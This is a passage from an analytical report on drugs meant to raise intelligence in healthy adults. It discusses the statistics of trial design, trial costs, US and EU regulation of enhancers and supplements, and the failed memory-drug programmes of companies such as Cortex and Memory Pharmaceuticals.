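Very few healthy adults have taken any of these drugs in a study of learning. In the main comparisons of the valproate and fluoxetine trials, only 21 healthy men took the drug. Both trials measured a narrow skill after five to seven days of practice.

Growth-factor drugs have had more safety testing. Petty and colleagues (1994) gave single doses of NGF to healthy volunteers, many of whom developed muscle aches within hours. Athira gave fosgonimeton to healthy people before its Alzheimer's trials. AlzeCure gave healthy volunteers ACD856 for a week and reported no serious safety problems. It also reported changes in brain waves, which suggested that the drug had reached the brain. None of these studies was designed to test whether months of treatment would improve a healthy person's thinking. No published trial of a growth factor or TrkB drug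 seems to have measured general intelligence in healthy adults.

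## Whether a trial could detect a useful gain

A gain of 3 IQ points might be worth having, but most trials in healthy adults have been too small to detect one. Such a gain is also hard to detect because able volunteers get full marks on easy tests, almost everyone improves with practice, and people who take a stimulant can often tell it isn't a placebo.

### Tests that are too easy

Researchers often recruit students, who tend to be good at tests. Batistela and colleagues also excluded four men who scored below average on intelligence tests. Some of the tests in their trial proved too easy. Everyone got full marks on the sustained-attention test, three of the four groups had perfect scores on the second part of a planning test, and every group, including the placebo group, got 98–99% of the sums right in a memory task. Methylphenidate could not have raised those scores much, however well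 it worked.

Tests designed for patients can leave healthy adults even less room to improve. Husain and Mehta note in *Cognitive enhancement by drugs in health and disease* (2011) that the scales used in dementia trials often have this problem. Computerised tests that record reaction times can avoid it, because nobody reaches a maximum score, but reacting faster is not the same as reasoning better. An adaptive test is a better way to measure reasoning. It gives harder questions to people who answer correctly, so everyone gets about half of them right.

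### Practice

Sommer and Arendasy (2025), in *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, summarise several meta-analyses of retaking ability tests. Repeating the identical test raises scores by 0.37–0.42 standard deviations, or about 6 points on an IQ scale. Taking a different version raises them by 0.22–0.23 standard deviations, or about 3.4 points. The gains are larger in more able people and can still be noticeable after several years, but they don't seem to extend to broader abilities.

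A placebo group removes most of the problem, but a crossover trial can make a drug look less useful than it is. If the drug helps people find a good strategy for the puzzles in the first session, they will still know that strategy when they take the placebo in the second.

Volunteers could instead practice the tests before the trial starts, so that most of their learning is already done. *The Impact of Situational Test Anxiety on Retest Effects* cites a meta-analysis by Scharfen and colleagues in which scores stopped rising at about the third sitting. Two practice sessions should therefore be enough for many tests.

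### Guessing the treatment

Sandkühler, Kersting and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of creatine supplementation on cognitive performance*, asked 73 people at the end of their trial which supplement they had taken first, and 59% guessed correctly. Chance could explain this (p = 0.08), but two differences could have helped people tell the supplements apart. Creatine slowly settled in water while the placebo dissolved, and 17% of people reported side effects on creatine, compared with 4% on placebo.

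Stimulants are harder to disguise. The men in the trial by Repantis and colleagues felt clearly less tired on methylphenidate. Suppose 80% of people on a drug and 20% of those on placebo believe they took the drug, and this belief adds 3 points to a test score. The drug group would then score 1.8 points higher (0.6 × 3) even if the drug did nothing.

Participants' belief that they have taken the drug may add less than that to their scores. In 2011 Looby and Earleywine gave students a placebo and told them it was methylphenidate. The students felt more stimulated but did no better on mental tests. Researchers should still ask every participant to guess whether they received the drug or the placebo, and they could use a placebo that causes similar sensations to the drug, such as a dry mouth.

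### Testing many outcomes

If a drug has no effect, a researcher who makes 45 independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold still has a 90% chance of at least one positive result (1 − 0.95⁴⁵). Repantis and colleagues made 45 comparisons, including ratings of mood. Twelve passed the threshold, but only three survived a correction for the number of comparisons. Chance alone would produce about two positive results, so some of the other nine were probably real, but there is no way to tell which from the trial.

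Analysing subgroups separately increases the number of comparisons in a trial. *Single-Dose Creatine Reduces Sleep Deprivation-Induced Deterioration in Cognitive Performance*, a 2026 trial in sleep-deprived people, reports separate results for women, vegetarians and non-vegetarians. Before correction for multiple comparisons, vegetarians improved on tests of working memory, language speed and vigilance, while non-vegetarians improved on logic and arithmetic. Creatine might help the two groups in different ways, but chance could easily produce the same pattern.

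Whether a trial finds a gain can also depend on the analysis. In Sandkühler and colleagues' trial, the p-value for digit span ranged from 0.009 to 0.37 depending on how they treated extreme scores. They had named digit span and a reasoning test as their main outcomes before the trial, so they could not choose whichever of their ten tests looked best. Husain and Mehta point out that researchers have no agreed set of tests for healthy people, which makes it hard to compare drugs.

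### How many people a trial needs

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power) and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if the drug does nothing. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is:

n = 15.7 / SMD²

The 15.7 is twice the square of 1.96 + 0.84, the values for 5% significance and 80% power. The formula divides by the square of the standardised mean difference, so detecting a gain one third as large requires nine times as many people.

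| True gain | Two groups, tested once | Two groups, also tested before treatment | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 IQ point | 3,500 per group | 1,270 per group | 710 in all |
| 3 IQ points | 390 per group | 140 per group | 78 in all |
| 7 IQ points | 72 per group | 26 per group | 14 in all |

The last two columns assume a correlation of 0.8 between a person's scores on the two occasions. A crossover trial then needs 15.7 × (1 − 0.8)/SMD² people in all, a tenth of the total for two groups tested once. The smallest trials would need a few more people than the formula gives, and all would need extra to allow for dropouts. Sandkühler and colleagues lost 24 people, 18 of whom said they had no time.

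A correlation of 0.8 may be too high for short tests. The standard errors in the creatine trial imply a correlation of about 0.66 for both digit span and the ten-minute reasoning test. At 0.66, a crossover trial would need about 130 people to detect a gain of 3 points. Longer tests give more consistent scores, so adding half an hour of testing could be cheaper than recruiting another 50 volunteers.

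Crossover trials also fail when a drug's effects last. If a drug permanently adds 3 points to a test score, people who take the placebo first score 3 points higher on the drug, but people who take the drug first keep their gain in the placebo session and show no difference. The average difference is 1.5 points, half the true effect, so the trial would need four times as many people to detect it.

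Creatine suits a crossover because brain levels return to normal within about five weeks after people stop taking it, and the trial gave each supplement for six weeks. When a lasting effect rules out a crossover, researchers can still recruit many fewer people if they test everyone before treatment and adjust for those scores, as the middle column of the table shows.

### How published trials compare

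The stimulant studies that Ilieva and colleagues pooled had about 29 participants each. With a crossover design and a correlation of 0.7, a study that size has an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point gain but only a 28% chance of detecting a 3-point gain. It would also overestimate any 3-point gain it detected, because a result must reach about 4.2 points to be significant. The trial by Repantis and colleagues, with 16 men per drug, could reliably detect only gains of about 8 points or more on a single test, and Batistela's trial, with nine participants per group, only gains of about 20 or more.

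Research on creatine has the same weakness. *Creatine and improvement in cognitive function*, a European evaluation of a health claim, found nine studies in healthy people under normal conditions, each with 14 to 123 participants. The largest, Sandkühler's, could reliably detect a gain of 3 or 4 points.

In 2003, Rae and colleagues reported that creatine raised the scores of 45 young vegetarians by about one standard deviation, or 15 points on an IQ scale. The trial by Sandkühler and colleagues was more than large enough to test for a gain of that size. They found that their results were more than five million times as likely if creatine did nothing as if it had an effect that large. Their best estimate for reasoning was a gain of about 1 point, and testing whether that gain is real would take a crossover trial of about 1,200 people.

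The same applies to the gain of up to 7 points that users of Dw629's compounds reported. A trial with 26 people per group, tested before and after, would probably show whether the average gain is that large. A seller who claims a gain of 10 or 15 points can't reasonably blame the difficulty of measurement for not having run such a trial.

### What a trial would cost

In *Variation in the estimated costs of pivotal clinical benefit trials*, Moore, Heyward and colleagues estimated the cost of 225 trials that supported new American drug approvals between 2015 and 2017. The median cost was $19 million per trial, $41,413 per patient and $3,685 per clinic visit, and the median trial enrolled 495 people. Many of these patients needed far more care than a healthy volunteer would, so for a short trial the cost per visit is probably a better guide than the cost per patient. The table uses both and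 assumes three visits per person.

| Trial | People | At the cost per patient | At the cost per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 points, two groups | 144 | $6 million | $1.6 million |
| 3 points, crossover | 78 | $3.2 million | $0.9 million |
| 3 points, two groups | 780 | $32 million | $8.6 million |
| 1 point, two groups | 7,000 | $290 million | $77 million |

The last figure is close to $77.2 million, the upper end that *From Signal to Certainty*, a paper on lung disease trials, gives for trials with more than 1,000 people. Altman estimated that the whole field received $5–25 million a year. The field could have paid for several crossover trials able to detect 3 points, but a conventional trial able to detect 1 point would have taken at least three years of its funding.

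Longer treatment costs more. In *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development*, Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues (2025) estimated that companies spend $6,475 on research for each month that a patient spends in a trial. At that rate, treating and following 780 people for a year would cost about $61 million. The figure includes laboratory research and overheads, so a university could probably run the trial for much less.

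### What would count as a real gain

The best main outcome would be a single score from varied tests of reasoning, memory and speed. Researchers could pay participants for correct answers, because otherwise a stimulant might raise scores only by making a dull test more interesting.

Even a clear rise in test scores may not lead to better performance at work. In *Putting Brain Training to the Test* (2010), Owen and colleagues had 11,430 people practise mental tasks online for six weeks. Participants improved on the tasks they practised but not on other tests, even closely related ones. A drug acts on the brain more generally than a computer game does, so it might affect a wider range of tasks, although the knapsack trial gives reason to doubt this.

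If a gain of 3 IQ points raises job performance by 0.08 standard deviations, a trial measuring job performance would need about 2,450 people per group to detect the effect, over six times as many as a trial using an intelligence test. Researchers would also have to record hours worked, because a stimulant might increase output simply by keeping people at their desks longer.

Learning over several months is a good compromise. Volunteers could take the drug or placebo during a course in programming or a new language, then sit an exam a few weeks after stopping. The exam would measure something useful, and a drug that only made people feel sharp on the day would have no advantage. This design would also suit drugs meant to increase plasticity.

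### How long a safety trial must last

Finding out whether a drug's benefit fades with daily use, and what happens when people stop, would take at least several months.

ICH E1, an international guideline for drug regulators, gives a rough minimum for testing medicines that people take long term for conditions that are not life-threatening. It calls for about 1,500 people to have taken the drug, including 300–600 for six months and 100 for a year. Even if none of those 100 people has a serious reaction during the year, the true rate could be as high as 3%. Researchers would need to treat about 30,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a reaction that affects 1 person in 10,000.

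A year-long trial with 390 people on the drug could measure a 3-point gain and find common harms, but rare harms would probably appear only after many more people had taken it.

### Surveys, self-experiments and online trials

Enthusiasts have collected a lot of data cheaply. In 2016 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander asked his readers to rate nootropics from 0 to 10, and several hundred replied. Such a survey can help identify which substances deserve a trial, but it has no placebo group, and people who like a substance are more likely to keep taking it and to answer questions about it.

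A careful self-experiment is better evidence. The user prepares identical capsules of drug and placebo, takes them in random order and looks up which was which only at the end. Branwen tested small doses of LSD on himself this way and found no benefit.

Even a trial on one person can be informative. Suppose someone practises a short test until their scores level off, then takes the test on 60 days, 30 on the drug and 30 on a placebo. If their daily scores vary half as much as scores do between people, the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 5 points. If 50 people did the same and all responded about equally, pooling their results could reveal a gain of less than 1 point. The method works only for drugs that wear off within a day, and a short daily test measures much less than general intelligence.

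Szigeti and colleagues (2021) pooled self-experiments in *Self-Blinding Citizen Science to Explore Psychedelic Microdosing*. Volunteers hid their own psychedelics in capsules and followed online instructions for mixing these with placebos. The 191 who finished reported better wellbeing after four weeks, whether they had taken microdoses or only placebo. Microdoses had a small advantage on some shorter-term measures, but this could be because participants correctly guessed what they had taken. Without a placebo for comparison, users would probably have credited the drug with the whole improvement.

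Online trials can also be large enough to find very small effects. COSMOS, an American trial in older adults, compared a daily multivitamin with placebo and tested participants online, by telephone or in person. Vyas and colleagues (2024) combined the results for more than 5,000 people and found that the multivitamin improved overall cognition by 0.07 standard deviations, or about 1 point on an IQ scale. The gain may reflect protection against ageing or poor diet, so it is weak evidence about young adults, but it shows that researchers can detect an effect this small.

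Remote testing seems accurate enough too. Sandkühler and colleagues switched to testing by video call during the COVID-19 pandemic, and participants' scores varied no more than those in earlier studies. If pills, postage and payments cost $200 per person, a trial of 7,000 people would cost $1.4 million, plus management costs.

Researchers can post creatine to volunteers' homes, but they can't do the same with an untested growth factor. Volunteers taking prescription stimulants would need medical checks. Online trials are therefore most useful for cheap supplements with small effects. A new drug that might add 10 points would need close medical supervision, but researchers could test for a gain that large in a few dozen people.

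## Whether the law stands in the way

US law does not require a drug to treat or prevent disease, so it does not rule out selling one to make healthy people more intelligent, though a company would face other obstacles. Many people believe that such a drug could not be sold legally, however good its trial results were. In 1982 Durk Pearson and Sandy Shaw wrote in Reason's *Health & Welfare* column that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs only to treat or prevent disease, and that this had held back investment in drugs for intelligence. Dw629 and Altman make similar arguments.

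### What counts as a drug in the United States

The U.S. Code's *Definitions; generally* defines drugs to include products meant to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and products other than food "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". According to an appeals court ruling published by Justia, Congress added the second clause in 1938 because the disease requirement had left out some products, such as slimming remedies, since obesity did not count as a disease. Memory is a function of the body, so a pill sold to improve it is a drug, and the FDA can approve it if it is safe and effective for that purpose.

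The FDA has approved many drugs that treat no disease, including the first contraceptive pill in 1960. The legal scholar Patricia Zettler describes several cosmetic examples, including Botox for frown lines, in *Non-Therapeutic Uses and the FDA* (2018). She adds that the FDA has no authority to weigh social or moral objections, so it could not reject an enhancer on the grounds that it might give some people an unfair advantage.

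The closest precedent is caffeine, which the FDA has allowed in tablets as a non-prescription drug for healthy people since 1988. The FDA's *Over-the-Counter (OTC) Monograph M011* (2022) lets sellers call the tablets an "alertness aid" that helps to restore alertness in someone who is tired or drowsy, but requires the label to warn that they are for occasional use and no substitute for sleep. The FDA therefore accepts a mental benefit in people who aren't ill, but only one that returns a tired person to normal.

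The FDA does not seem to have issued any guidance on drugs that would enhance a rested person. Its clearest statement on enhancement concerns devices. In 2016 it said it would not require prior review of low-risk products for "general wellness", including those meant to improve mental acuity or learning capacity. That policy helps the makers of brain-training games but not drug companies.

### How well the approved cosmetic drugs work

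Zettler concludes that the FDA has not treated cosmetic uses very differently from medical ones. It has approved drugs with modest benefits and drugs with serious risks. The results below come from her account. The SMD (standardized mean difference) column is a rough conversion that assumes improvement is normally distributed with the same spread on the drug and on placebo.

| Drug and year approved | Result | On the drug | On placebo | Approximate SMD | Risks |
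|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogaine, 1988 | Moderate to dense hair regrowth in men | 26% | 11% | 0.6 | Scalp irritation |
| Propecia, 1997 | More hair after a year | 65% | 37% | 0.7 | Harm to male fetuses; later, a higher risk of aggressive prostate cancer |
| Botox Cosmetic, 2002 | No frown lines or only mild ones | 80% | 3% | 2.7 | Rarely, spread of the toxin, which can stop a person breathing |
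| Kybella, 2015 | Less fat under the chin | 70% | 19% | 1.4 | Facial nerve injury; death of tissue where injected |

Rogaine, the weakest of these drugs, has almost three times the effect that methylphenidate has in rested adults (an effect size of 0.21). If 11% of people on placebo reached some target score on a memory test, only about 15% would reach it on methylphenidate. A company that asked the FDA to approve a current stimulant for enhancement might therefore fail because its effect is too small, even if the FDA had no objection to enhancement.

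These precedents are only a partial guide because, as Zettler points out, most involve cosmetic uses, and the FDA might assess a performance enhancer differently. In *The Coming Collision of Ethics and the FDA* (2012), Pine likewise finds that nothing in the statute prevents approval, but expects that a drug for normal, healthy adults would have a hard time getting approved.

### Agreeing on what to measure

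A company must choose an endpoint, the result its trial will use to judge the drug. In the cosmetic trials, the FDA accepted people's ratings of their own appearance, because the treatment is meant to make people satisfied with how they look. Self-ratings are much less convincing for thinking, because people can feel sharper without scoring better, as in the Adderall trial.

The FDA has been cautious about cognitive endpoints even in patients. For schizophrenia, researchers funded by the US government spent years assembling a standard set of tests, and the FDA also wanted evidence that a drug improved everyday functioning. The Pink Sheet's *FDA Eyes Framework For Cognitive Function Claims In Depression* reports that the agency asked outside advisers to discuss endpoints and trial designs for depression. In 2018 the agency let the makers of the antidepressant vortioxetine add results on processing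 speed to the label. Nobody has done this work for healthy adults. If the FDA also wanted proof of a practical benefit, such as better performance at work, a drug that added 3 IQ points might need a trial of several thousand people.

Cephalon, the maker of modafinil, came close to testing the FDA's attitude to enhancement when it applied to sell a longer-acting version, Nuvigil, for jet lag. According to Pharmaceutical Executive's *Brave Neuro World*, the FDA gave the application a priority review and then missed its own deadline by months. The neuroscientist Anjan Chatterjee told the magazine that the agency was "in a real quandary", because approval might open the way to enhancement but many people were already taking such drugs.

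Cephalon tested a jet lag drug on 427 people it flew from the United States to France. When given a chance to nap, those on the higher dose took about 12 minutes to fall asleep, compared with 5 on placebo, but their own ratings of their symptoms improved only slightly. Sleep Review's *Approval of Drug for Jet Lag Up in the Air* reports that both results were statistically significant, but the FDA turned the application down in 2010 after questioning how robust the ratings were. The agency's stated objection was to the data, not to treating healthy travellers. The case shows how a company can avoid the question of enhancement by presenting an ordinary problem as a disorder. Cephalon had already won approval for modafinil in "shift work disorder", excessive sleepiness in people who work at night.

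### How much harm a regulator will accept

The FDA approves a drug when its benefits outweigh its risks for a particular use. No law sets a stricter limit on risk for healthy people, but a smaller benefit justifies less risk. Until 2006, the FDA restricted silicone breast implants to reconstruction, while allowing saline implants for cosmetic use as well. Zettler thinks the agency probably believed that only reconstruction justified the extra risks then associated with silicone.

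This problem has already arisen with modafinil as a treatment for patients. In 2006 the FDA declined to approve a version for children with ADHD, and BioWorld reports that Cephalon abandoned it after a single suspected case of Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a dangerous skin reaction. In 2010 the European Medicines Agency concluded that modafinil's benefits outweighed its risks only in narcolepsy, and advised countries to stop approving it for shift workers. The FDA kept its approval for shift workers, so the outcome depends heavily on how each regulator judges the risks and benefits.

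Nova Policy Network's *Reassessing FDA Pathways for Nootropics and Cognitive Enhancers* says that nobody has a validated way to weigh the risks and benefits of enhancement in healthy people. That is true, but the same could once have been said of wrinkle treatments, and the FDA still approved Botox. An enhancer would probably have to be safer than Botox, because people might take it every day for decades and it would act on the whole brain.

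### The European definition

European Union law also defines medicines broadly. Directive 2001/83/EC covers substances presented as treating or preventing disease, and substances given to people with the aim of "restoring, correcting or modifying physiological functions" through an effect on the body's chemistry or immune system. An enhancer could be a medicine because it modifies a function, even if the person taking it has nothing to restore or correct.

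In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed the meaning of "modifying" in the definition of a medicine. German prosecutors had charged two men with selling herbal mixtures containing synthetic cannabinoids, which they considered unauthorised medicines. The court ruled that the definition excludes substances that change how the body works without any immediate or long-term benefit to health. It therefore excluded these mixtures, which were harmful and taken only for intoxication.

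An American court took a broader view in a case Zettler describes. It treated unlabelled nitrous oxide sold outside a rock concert as a drug, because buyers and sellers both knew what it was for.

A company selling an enhancer in Europe might have to argue that clearer thinking is a benefit to health. It would have a reasonable case, since EU regulators approve contraceptives for healthy women, but no court seems to have decided the point. If the company lost, its product would fall outside medicines law but would not automatically be illegal. Each country could control it in some other way, as Germany did with a 2016 law on new psychoactive substances.

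### Controlled substances

A separate set of laws applies to drugs that people might abuse. The *Controlled Substance Schedules* of the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) divide them into five groups:

| Schedule | Criteria | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| I | High potential for abuse and no accepted medical use | LSD, heroin |
| II | High potential for abuse, with possible severe dependence | Amphetamine, methylphenidate |
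| III | Less potential for abuse | Testosterone, ketamine |
| IV | Low potential compared with Schedule III | Modafinil, diazepam (Valium) |
| V | Low potential compared with Schedule IV | Some cough medicines with codeine |

The United States controls modafinil, although published reviews disagree about this. The DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (1999) placed it in Schedule IV, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Schedule IV* (2025) still lists it there. Amphetamine and methylphenidate have been in Schedule II since 1971, according to the DEA's *Scheduling Actions*.

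Anyone who does research with modafinil must register with the DEA, store the drug securely, take inventories and keep records. Schedule II drugs need tighter security, and the DEA limits how much of them manufacturers may produce each year. Schedule I drugs are the hardest to work with, which affects anyone in the United States who wants to test whether LSD or psilocybin can reopen a critical period.

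These rules add cost and delay, but they don't explain why there is so little research. Roberts and colleagues found 24 usable studies of methylphenidate in rested adults and only 14 of modafinil, although methylphenidate is more strictly controlled. This comparison is rough, because methylphenidate is the older drug and many of the studies took place outside the United States. Creatine, klotho and growth factors are better evidence. They are not controlled, yet researchers have run few large trials of them in healthy people either.

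A new enhancer could become a controlled substance if people enjoyed taking it. Controlling modafinil delayed its sales only slightly, because the DEA completed its decision about five weeks after the FDA approved the drug.

### Off-label use

A doctor can prescribe modafinil off-label to a healthy person who wants to concentrate better, even though the FDA has never assessed that use. Growth hormone is an exception because Congress has restricted its distribution to approved uses.

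A company generally may not promote its drug for an unapproved purpose. Cephalon, for example, could not have advertised modafinil to healthy students without running trials and winning approval for that use. Zettler suggests that the makers of Rogaine and Propecia may have sought approval for hair loss because they wanted to advertise it.

In 2016 the American Medical Association adopted a policy discouraging the nonmedical use of prescription drugs to enhance thinking in healthy people, as Parks reports in *Physicians confront the rise of "smart drugs"*. The policy is not legally binding, but it may make some doctors reluctant to prescribe.

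### Supplements

Supplement makers have a much easier route to market in the United States. They may claim that a product affects the body's structure or function, for example by supporting memory, as long as they don't claim that it treats a disease. They are supposed to have evidence for the claim but don't have to submit it to the FDA. The Petrie-Flom Center's *The False Promise of Smart Pills in a Loosely Regulated Market* (2024) gives the examples of AlphaBRAIN and NooCube, whose labels advertise sharper thinking but also state that the FDA has not evaluated the claims.

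This gives a seller little reason to run a good trial. A trial might show that the product doesn't work, while a rival who never ran one can make the same claim. If the trial succeeded, rivals could use the result to sell their own versions, since the ingredients are often cheap and widely available.

Regulators can challenge a false claim later, but this can take years. In 2017 the Federal Trade Commission and New York State sued the maker of Prevagen, a supplement sold for memory. The company's own trial had found no significant benefit across all participants, and it relied on results from subgroups. Nearly eight years later, a court ordered the company to stop making the memory claims.

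The law also limits what companies can sell as supplements. A supplement must contain a dietary ingredient, such as a vitamin or herb, and generally can't contain something a company has already tested as a drug. A company with a newly invented molecule therefore has to go through drug approval, while the easy supplement route is open mainly to ingredients that people already eat.

In the European Union, sellers may use a health claim only after the European Food Safety Authority assesses the evidence and the European Commission and member states authorise it. The authority rejected a proposed claim that creatine improves thinking. Sellers may say that iron, zinc and iodine contribute to normal cognitive function, but that claim is about getting enough of a nutrient, not about exceeding normal ability.

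The European system has gaps too. Decisions on many claims for plant extracts have been on hold for more than a decade, and sellers can often keep using them in the meantime. Politicians can also block a claim that the science supports. The authority accepted that caffeine increases alertness, but the European Parliament blocked the claim in 2016, partly because it might have encouraged young people to consume energy drinks. *Supplements 101* (Nicolle, 2026) reports that sellers are still unsure how to define nootropics and what they may claim about them.

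Reviewing health claims in advance prevents some unsupported ones, but it hasn't led to many large trials of enhancement. A European company can still sell creatine using an EU-authorised claim about muscle performance, and let customers read elsewhere about its possible effects on the brain.

### Routes around the normal system

The federal "right to try" law, passed in 2018, covers experimental treatments only for people with life-threatening illnesses. Some US states have tried to widen access. In 2023 Montana removed the requirement that a patient be terminally ill, which could allow healthy people to take a drug that has completed only a first safety trial. A second Montana law, passed in 2025, lets clinics obtain a state licence to provide such treatments.

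A state can't cancel federal law. The FDA has authority only if a product, or one of its ingredients, crosses a state or national border, but Zettler notes that this almost always happens in modern manufacturing. A Montana clinic that sold an unapproved enhancer would therefore depend partly on the FDA choosing not to act. So far, no clinic seems to have used the state law to sell a drug for enhancement.

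Offshore clinics avoid the FDA more completely, as Minicircle does for its klotho trial in Honduras. Próspera, a special economic zone on the Honduran island of Roatán, offers businesses unusually flexible regulation. Its future is uncertain because Honduras's Supreme Court ruled such zones unconstitutional in 2024, though Próspera continued to operate.

Online sellers simply label their products "for research use only". *The impact of neuroscience on society* (Sahakian, Bruhl and colleagues, 2015) warns that some drugs sold online have no published trials of safety or effectiveness. The label doesn't protect a seller who clearly expects people to take the product, since the FDA can consider the product's design, its marketing and the circumstances of sale. But there are too many small sellers for the FDA to pursue them all.

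Compounding pharmacies, which prepare medicines for individual patients, are another source. They may use only certain ingredients and need a prescription. In 2023 the FDA named several peptides (short chains of amino acids) as possible safety risks in compounded drugs. These included dihexa and Semax, which people take to improve memory or attention. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who became health secretary in 2025, has called for easier access to peptides, and the restrictions were under review in 2026.

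All these routes make it easier to take a drug than to learn whether it works. A clinic abroad could run a placebo-controlled trial, but it has little reason to give half its customers a placebo if they will pay for the treatment without a trial.

### Which barriers are law and which are practice

| Barrier | Law or practice | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The belief that the FDA approves drugs only for disease | Neither | An application for a drug that improves thinking in healthy adults |
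| No accepted endpoint | Practice | Agreement with the FDA on a set of tests and a measure of everyday benefit |
| Low tolerance of harm | Law requires the comparison with benefits, but judgement sets the limit | A larger gain, or long trials showing that the drug is very safe |
| Restrictions on controlled drugs | Law | A change of schedule, or a drug with little potential for abuse |
| Supplement claims without prior proof | Law | A requirement to submit trials before making a claim |

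Legal barriers matter most for existing drugs and least for the new molecules that might produce a large gain. For a new drug, the bigger problem is probably uncertainty about which endpoint the FDA would accept, because a company could spend years on a trial and then learn that the agency wanted a different measure.

A company could reduce that risk at little cost by asking the FDA for a meeting before the trial. It could also request a special protocol assessment, in which the agency reviews a trial's design in advance. Cephalon did this for jet lag and still didn't win approval, so agreement on the design is no guarantee. But no company seems to have publicly asked the FDA to approve a drug for raising intelligence in rested, healthy adults, so nobody can be sure how the agency would respond.

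## Why drug companies do not pursue it

The FDA's likely response matters only if a company first finds a drug and expects to profit from it. A few companies developed drugs to strengthen memory and tested them in healthy people, though their goal was to treat patients. According to Scientific American's *Turbocharging the Brain*, the journal Science named four of them in 2004 as examples of a trend: Cortex Pharmaceuticals, Memory Pharmaceuticals, Helicon Therapeutics and Sention. Sention went out of business, and none of the other three brought a memory drug to market.

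### Cortex and the ampakines

In 1993 Cortex, a small Californian company, licensed a group of compounds called ampakines from the University of California. Ampakines act on the AMPA receptor, which responds to glutamate.

They are positive allosteric modulators. An agonist takes glutamate's place and switches the receptor on. A positive allosteric modulator attaches to a different part of the receptor and does little alone, but it strengthens or prolongs the response when glutamate arrives. Suppose one connection carries a signal of 10 units and a neighbouring one carries none. An agonist that adds 5 units everywhere turns 10 and 0 into 15 and 5, which makes the two harder to tell apart. A modulator that adds 50% gives 15 and 0.

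The first results in people were encouraging. *Enhancement by an Ampakine of Memory Encoding in Humans* (Ingvar, 1997) reported better scores on four memory tests, including memory for smells and the positions of playing cards, but not on another task. Down To Earth's *Memory booster* (1997) described a Swedish study of men aged 65 to 73 in which a medium dose doubled memory scores and a higher dose raised them to the level of young people. The effect was small in younger volunteers.

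Cortex's first drug, CX516, was too weak to be practical. BioWorld reports that it had no effect in sleep-deprived healthy men at doses below 30 mg per kilogram of body weight, or 2.1 grams for a 70 kg man. The company's trial in patients with memory problems used less than half that dose and failed.

CX717 was much more potent. *Facilitation of Task Performance and Removal of the Effects of Sleep Deprivation* (Porrino, Daunais and colleagues, 2005) describes tests of the drug in monkeys that had learned to pick out a picture they had seen earlier. According to FDAnews' *Cortex Conducts Preclinical Sleep Deprivation Drug Study*, it raised the accuracy of rested monkeys from 75% to 90%. Going 30 to 36 hours without sleep cut accuracy by 15–25%, and a single dose restored it completely. One member of the research team worked for Cortex.

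DARPA's slides seem to overstate the effect of CX717, the lead compound in its programme on sleep loss, when they state that the drug restored performance in people. In a British trial, 16 healthy men stayed awake overnight after taking CX717 or a placebo. The planned analyses found no consistent improvement in performance or measured alertness at any dose. Only an exploratory analysis showed better attention, and only after the highest dose. Yet Cortex Pharmaceuticals told investors in its annual report for 2006 (*Form 10-K*) that the drug had made the men more alert.

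DARPA also paid for a larger trial at the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research. *Ampakine (CX717) effects on performance and alertness during simulated night shift work* (2007) reports that 48 volunteers worked four simulated night shifts in a row and slept at most four hours a day. Their performance worsened from night to night, and none of the three doses of CX717 prevented this. With 12 people per group, the trial could reliably detect only a very large effect, of about 1.1 standard deviations. But *Modafinil improves alertness, vigilance, and executive function during simulated night shifts* (Walsh, Randazzo and colleagues, 2004) had already reported clear gains over placebo in a similar test.

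The military result did not end the programme, because Cortex mainly wanted to treat ADHD and Alzheimer's disease. In early 2006 it announced that a high dose had reduced symptoms in adults with ADHD. Weeks later the FDA halted human testing because of apparent damage in animals. Cortex argued that the damage appeared only after death, when the fluid used to preserve the tissue reacted with dying cells. The FDA lifted the halt that autumn but limited the dose, and in October 2007 it refused to allow the next ADHD trial. BioWorld reported that Cortex's shares fell by 59% in response. An analyst, Elemer Piros, told the publication that the company's biggest problem was money, and that it had never had enough for "multiple shots on goal".

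Cortex Pharmaceuticals' accounts support Piros's view. The company spent $13.3 million on research in 2006 and had lost about $80 million since it was founded. In 2012 it merged with another company and turned to breathing disorders.

Cortex had licensed another ampakine, farampator, to the Dutch company Organon. *Acute effects of the ampakine farampator on memory and information processing* (2006) describes a crossover trial in 16 healthy people with an average age of 66. One dose improved short-term memory but appeared to impair episodic memory, such as recall of word lists and pictures learned earlier, which would be a drawback for a student preparing for an exam. Side effects may explain part of the impairment, since people who had headaches, drowsiness or nausea remembered less than those who didn't.

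Cortex had given CX717 to 104 healthy volunteers by early 2005, but safety results in healthy young and older people appeared only 20 years later, in *Safety, Tolerability and Pharmacokinetic Profile of the Low-Impact Ampakine CX717* (Radin, Cerne and colleagues, 2025). Other companies may have similar unpublished data.

### Memory Pharmaceuticals and Helicon

The other two companies grew out of research on how memories become permanent. When a nerve cell receives certain signals, it makes a messenger called cyclic AMP, which helps the protein CREB switch on genes needed for long-term memory. The enzyme phosphodiesterase-4 (PDE4) breaks down cyclic AMP, so a PDE4 inhibitor should prolong the signal and make a memory more likely to last.

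By the time Scientific American reviewed the field, researchers had made more than 30 kinds of genetically altered mice that learned and remembered better than normal, but most of the 200 or so mutations they had tried made memory worse. Alcino Silva of the University of California, Los Angeles, recalled one mouse that learned simple things unusually fast but could not learn complicated ones at all.

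Memory Pharmaceuticals, which the Nobel laureate Eric Kandel helped to found, worked on PDE4 inhibitors and on MEM 3454, a drug that activates a type of nicotinic receptor. In 2006 the company reported that healthy volunteers did better on a measure of memory at one dose level of MEM 3454 than on placebo. Several trials in patients then failed, the company laid off staff, and in 2008 Roche bought it for about $50 million, or less than $1 a share. Roche then tested MEM 3454 in more than 200 people with schizophrenia and found no improvement in their thinking.

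Helicon's story is similar. The company raised more than $100 million, partly to develop a PDE4 inhibitor for memory loss, but never got a drug into late-stage trials. In 2012 it merged with a company financed by the billionaire Kenneth Dart, whose money kept it going. Helicon's co-founder, Tim Tully, said he had once hoped to make memory drugs for his parents. He thought the drugs might help someone with severe memory loss but were "probably going to be too dangerous for anyone else".

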